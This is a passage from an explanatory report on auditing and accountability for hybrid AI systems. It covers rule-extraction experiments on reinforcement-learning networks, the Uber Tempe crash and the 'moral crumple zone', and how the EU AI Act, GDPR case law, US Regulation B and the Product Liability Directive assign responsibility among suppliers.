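| Lossless coding | Whether a compressed log can be restored exactly | Passed, but the files were 8–10% larger than with ordinary compression |
| Rule coverage | How often the eight rule sets together had a rule for the current state | 98% of steps on CartPole, 96% on Acrobot |
| Behavioural agreement | Whether two networks choose the same action in new states | 51.4% on CartPole, not measured on Acrobot |
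| Composition quality | How well a policy built from all eight rule sets performs | 206 on CartPole, where the networks averaged 331; −443 on Acrobot, where they all scored −500 |
| Value-model reliability | Whether learned estimates of future reward are usable | Failed on both tasks |

Liu found that two networks with overlapping rule sets often chose different actions on CartPole. Liu measured overlap as the number of rules two sets share divided by the number of distinct rules in the two sets combined. The average across all 28 pairs of networks was 0.56. Liu then compared the actions of one pair, whose overlap was 0.58, in 10,000 new states. Their rule sets gave the same action in all 77 conditions they had in common, but the networks chose the same action in only 51.4% of the states, which is about the rate expected by chance with two possible actions.

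One possible reason is that each rule covers a range of states, within which the networks can act differently. The networks also behaved very differently in states typical of each other's runs. In 5,000 states from the second network's runs, the first chose one direction 4,994 times, while the second split its choices almost evenly.

This is a useful counterexample, but it gives little evidence of how often the problem occurs. Liu compared the behaviour of only one pair of networks, and they differed greatly in skill. One reached the maximum score of 500, while the other averaged 131, the lowest of the eight. Two good networks might agree much more often. The study also has a single author, only eight seeds per task and one hardware and software set-up, and Liu didn't publicly register the predictions in advance. Others can check the analysis because the code and data are public, but an auditor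 can't use the results to judge how well extracted rules would describe a driving policy.

The integrity checks also have limits. Liu changed one reward in a copy of a 100,000-decision log, and the checking program rejected the copy at the first step. But Liu deliberately left the hashes unchanged, whereas a careful forger would recalculate them. Liu also notes that neither the hash chain nor the replay can prove that the original logger was honest.

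Another experiment shows why it helps to test a system with a component removed. Liu trained CartPole networks with rules that chose the action whenever a rule applied, then tested the networks with and without the rules. One network scored 96 with its rules and 486 without them. Another scored 500 with its rules and 218 without them. An auditor who saw only the scores with rules would have blamed the first network for failures its rules caused, and credited the second with a success that depended on its rules.

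The rules also distorted the training log that the program used to keep updating them. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from steps on which a rule had forced the action. The program withdrew no rules in any of the eight runs. An auditor could easily mistake such a log for strong evidence that the network agreed with the rules.

### Are symbolic parts auditable by design?

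Guo and colleagues, who surveyed 150 papers, argue that combining neural networks with symbols can make systems "inherently auditable". An auditor can read rules, named concepts and proofs, but not a network's parameters. They write that if a network supplies concepts to a set of rules, an auditor can trace any error "definitively" to a wrong concept or a wrong rule. The auditor can also correct a concept by hand and rerun the decision, which is a form of component substitution.

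In the payment example, anyone can read the threshold and work out what the rule would have done with a score of 0.76. Solozobov rates how much of a full decision record different kinds of system produce without extra logging. Of six groups of information, systems made only of rules supply five, hybrids of models and rules supply three, learned models with human reviewers supply one, and teams of language-model agents supply none. These ratings are one author's judgements, not measurements, but it makes sense that explicit rules leave better records than a network alone.

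"Definitively" is too strong. When the bank used a threshold chosen for model 12 with model 14, the model may have ranked payments as well as its designers intended, and the rule applied the threshold correctly. The error was in pairing that threshold with model 14. With the out-of-date history, the error was in the data. An auditor who had to blame either the network or the rule would get both cases wrong. The explanation can also be false if a concept doesn't mean what its name suggests.

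Liu's result on overlapping rules is weaker evidence against the survey than it might seem, because those rules were extracted from networks afterwards to describe them, while the survey is mostly about rules that take part in the decision. The experiment with forced actions is more relevant because its rules did take part. Those rules were fully readable, but finding out whether they helped or did harm still required a rerun without them.

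Guo and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that shortcuts create a "Faithfulness Problem", because an auditor can't trust a log that doesn't match the actual computation. They found formal reasoning traces in only a small fraction of the literature, and they consider attributing an outcome to particular agents in a group an unsolved problem.

They also report that clinicians' trust rose from about 67% to 94% when explanations based on medical concepts replaced purely neural ones. This shows that clinicians found the new explanations more convincing, but it doesn't show that the explanations were more accurate. Clinicians may find it harder to catch a false explanation in familiar medical terms than one they can't understand.

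## Who is answerable for a decision made by several components?

An auditor who has found out why a fraudulent payment went through still has to establish who is answerable for it. People can be answerable in several ways. They cause a harm if it wouldn't have happened without something they did. They are to blame if they could and should have acted differently. They are liable if the law can punish them or make them pay. They may also owe the person affected an explanation, even if nothing went wrong.

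Suppose the payment went through because a data company updates customers' histories only once a night. The company helped cause the loss, but it is hardly to blame if the bank ordered nightly updates. The bank may have to refund the customer even if none of its staff were careless. A credit agency may have to explain an accurate score to someone who couldn't get a loan.

### After the Tempe crash

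When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, its software had failed to predict her path and its operator was looking down. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because of distraction by a phone. It said Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It also cited the pedestrian, who was impaired and crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

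The NTSB investigates crashes to prevent future ones and does not assign fault, so its findings are not a ranking of blame. US law also keeps the agency's accident reports out of civil claims for damages. The NTSB addressed its recommendations to regulators, the state of Arizona, an association of motor-vehicle agencies and Uber.

In March 2019, the county attorney who reviewed the crash found no basis for criminally charging Uber, but a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. The operator pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with the woman's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash, so their claims never led to a trial about the software's design.

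### The moral crumple zone

This outcome seems to fit a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can likewise absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers, despite having had little control over what the system did. One of Elish's main examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors. Pilots used to supervising automation suddenly had to fly the aircraft with unreliable readings, yet much of the later discussion was about pilot error.

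Much of the evidence from Tempe supports this reading. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which means Uber could have expected it. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in its cars, and it rarely checked how operators behaved, although it had the means to do so.

The case for holding the operator responsible is also strong. Unlike the Air France pilots, the operator had working controls, a clear view and one main task, watching the road. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. If operators never had to answer for looking at their phones, they would have less reason to watch, and a test car may have no other safeguard when its software fails.

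The two arguments are compatible, because the operator's guilt doesn't reduce Uber's. But prosecuting operators probably does less to prevent crashes than changing the system. If most people's attention fades after hours of uneventful driving, the threat of prison will only partly help, whereas a second operator or a camera that detects when the operator looks away will help even when attention fades.

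In Austin, a Waymo car passed a school bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. The same question of who is answerable arises, because Waymo had designed the system so that one wrong answer from an assistant was enough to cause this.

### What the EU counts as an AI system

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. An introductory paragraph excludes systems that carry out operations automatically using rules defined only by people.

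The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are meant to clarify which software counts as an AI system under the Act. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The table applies them to some parts of hybrid systems. The last two rows are inferences, because the guidelines don't discuss such cases.

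| Part | Is it an AI system by itself? |
|---|---|
| A fraud model trained on labelled payments | Yes |
| An expert system that draws conclusions from encoded knowledge | Yes |
| The rule "send to review if the score is at least 0.75" | No, it only executes a fixed instruction |
| A probabilistic logic program | Probably, because it reasons from rules and facts |
| A shield computed from a safety model | Arguable: a program searches the model to build it, but the result may be a fixed table |

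The guidelines are inconsistent. They list search among the techniques that can make something an AI system, but exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves using a hand-written scoring formula. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticised an earlier version for having "replicated and magnified" the contradictions in the Act. The guidelines also exclude logistic regression, a simple statistical method, at least when it is used to speed up established optimisation methods. Many credit scores come from logistic regression, so a lender might argue that the Act doesn't cover them, even though the Act names credit scoring as a high-risk use.

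Adding a fixed rule to a trained model doesn't take the model outside the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), also non-binding, cover systems made of several AI systems. *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, says the draft treats them as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, so that companies can't escape the rules by splitting a system up. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) adds that human involvement doesn't by itself remove a system from the high-risk category, and that the draft leaves some room for assessing components separately.

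### Logs, oversight and suppliers

The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems and do not cover several of the earlier examples. It lists credit scoring as high-risk but expressly exempts fraud detection. An agent that handles a shop's refunds isn't on the list either. A self-driving car's software can be high-risk, but the Act leaves the detailed requirements for cars to vehicle-safety law.

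For the systems it does cover, Article 12 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*) requires automatic logging throughout the system's lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system after its release. The article doesn't explicitly require logs to connect a particular score to the rule that used it, which was the connection missing in the fraud example. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised.

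The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, stop them, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with suitable training and authority. If similar duties had applied in Tempe, an investigator could have asked whether Uber had made effective supervision possible before asking whether the operator was paying attention.

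The rules on suppliers changed in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Components that are publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the agreement rule, unless they are general-purpose AI models. If another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, that company becomes the new provider. The original provider must then share documentation and known failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. Breaking these rules can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

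The Omnibus also postponed most of the high-risk duties:

| Kind of system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't obvious whether retraining a model, or moving the threshold applied to its output, would count as a significant change.

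The Omnibus also lists the types of technology for which an outside assessor can be approved. Symbolic systems and machine learning have separate codes, but hybrids have none. An assessor of a hybrid presumably needs approval under both codes, but that doesn't show that the assessor knows how to examine the connection between the parts.

### When is a score a decision?

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already applies to many mixed systems. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

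*SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2023, involved a woman who couldn't get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting secret. It said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that treating the score as only preparation for the decision would leave a gap in people's protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

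MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that the answer depends mainly on how much weight lenders give the score. The Court left that for the German court to establish. An agency's legal duties can therefore depend on a rule that another company wrote and can change.

Suppose an agency gives an applicant a score of 580 and the bank's software rejects everyone below 600. The score determines the outcome, so under the ruling the agency has made a decision. If a loan officer instead examines every application below 600 and approves 40% of them, the score probably doesn't play the determining role the Court described.

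Now suppose the software rejects people only if they score below 600 and their debts exceed 40% of their income. If a third of low scorers have such debts, a low score leads to rejection in only a third of cases, far short of "almost all". Yet everyone the software rejects would have avoided rejection with a score of 600. The court didn't say whether to look at all low scorers or only at the person who complained.

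### What explanation is owed?

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company based its refusal on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain personal data equal weight, but according to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that her credit was good.

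An expert appointed by that court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and a list of other scores for comparison. The Court of Justice instead said that the person must be able to understand the decision well enough to contest it, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and clear enough for that. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", including which of the person's data it used. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

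A company can't withhold information simply by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

For the applicant with a score of 580, a useful explanation might be that paying off one overdue bill would have raised the score to 610, above the bank's threshold. The bank can't give this explanation alone because it can't calculate the new score, and the agency may not be able to either, because it may not know the threshold. Paying the bill also won't help if the bank has another rule that rejects anyone who has been in their job for less than a year and this applicant started six months ago. The agency's explanation would then be accurate, but the applicant still wouldn't know how to get the loan.

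Neither ruling specifies who must combine the two halves. Article 86 of the AI Act comes closer by requiring the organisation that made the decision, here the bank, to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring, so it probably won't have much effect until the classification rules apply in December 2027.

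Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give specific reasons for refusing a loan, or tell applicants that they can ask for them, whether the refusal came from a person or a program. Saying that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary also covers systems that combine scoring with human review. If the scoring stage rejects an application, the reasons must come from the factors scored. If the score falls in a middle band and a person then rejects the application, the reasons must come from both stages.

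This is simpler for applicants, who need to ask only the lender. But Regulation B covers only credit, and a reason such as "length of employment" doesn't tell applicants how many more months they need.

### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) may entitle people to compensation if they are harmed by a defective product placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable without proof that they were careless, and it expressly treats software as a product. A component can also be intangible, and the supplier of a defective component can be liable along with the manufacturer of the whole product.

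Suppose a carmaker buys a pedestrian detector from one company and a rule layer from another, and the car hits a cyclist. The cyclist must normally prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, which would be very hard without access to the software. The directive helps in several ways:

- If the cyclist presents a plausible claim, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence.
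- If a company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the cyclist need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to disprove it.

The cyclist can claim against the carmaker for a defect in the car as a whole, without having to work out which supplier's part was at fault. If several companies are liable, each is liable to the cyclist for the full amount, and they can then dispute among themselves who pays. A third party's mistake, such as a remote assistant's wrong answer, doesn't reduce what the manufacturer of a defective car owes the victim. Under these rules, companies also have good reason to keep full decision records, since a missing log may make it harder to disprove a presumed defect.

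The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a refused loan or a fraudulent payment.

### Where responsibility can fall between suppliers

Solozobov observes that responsibility is more diffuse in hybrid systems because different people own the model and the rules. The problem is worse when they work for different companies. The table shows some faults that can occur even when each supplier has delivered what it promised.

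| Fault | The supplier's defence | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained model gives lower scores, but the threshold stays the same | The new model ranks cases as well as the old one | A duty to announce the change and retest the threshold |
| The rules don't cover an unusual case | The software applies the rules the customer approved | Anyone responsible for the completeness of the rules |
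| Data arrive too late | The contract promised nightly updates | A requirement based on how the model uses the data |
| A free component has a bug | The licence promises nothing | A supplier the victim could realistically claim against |

EU law mostly holds the company that combines the components responsible for the whole system. This is sensible because that company is usually the only one that can test the components together. But it may be a small firm that can't inspect a large supplier's model, so its written agreements with suppliers matter.

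The liability of data suppliers is especially unclear. The Product Liability Directive doesn't treat information as a product, but a continuous data service can count as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, as a navigation system needs live traffic data. A company that sold a mislabelled set of training images may therefore escape liability under the directive, while one that supplies a faulty live map could be liable.

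Neither the AI Act's high-risk duties nor the directive applies to the fraudulent payment that scored 0.72. The customer may get a refund under payment law, but whether the bank can recover that money from the supplier of the model or the data depends largely on their contracts. If none of those contracts makes anyone responsible for rechecking the threshold after the model changes, the bank will probably bear the loss, and perhaps no one will have a duty to prevent the next loss.
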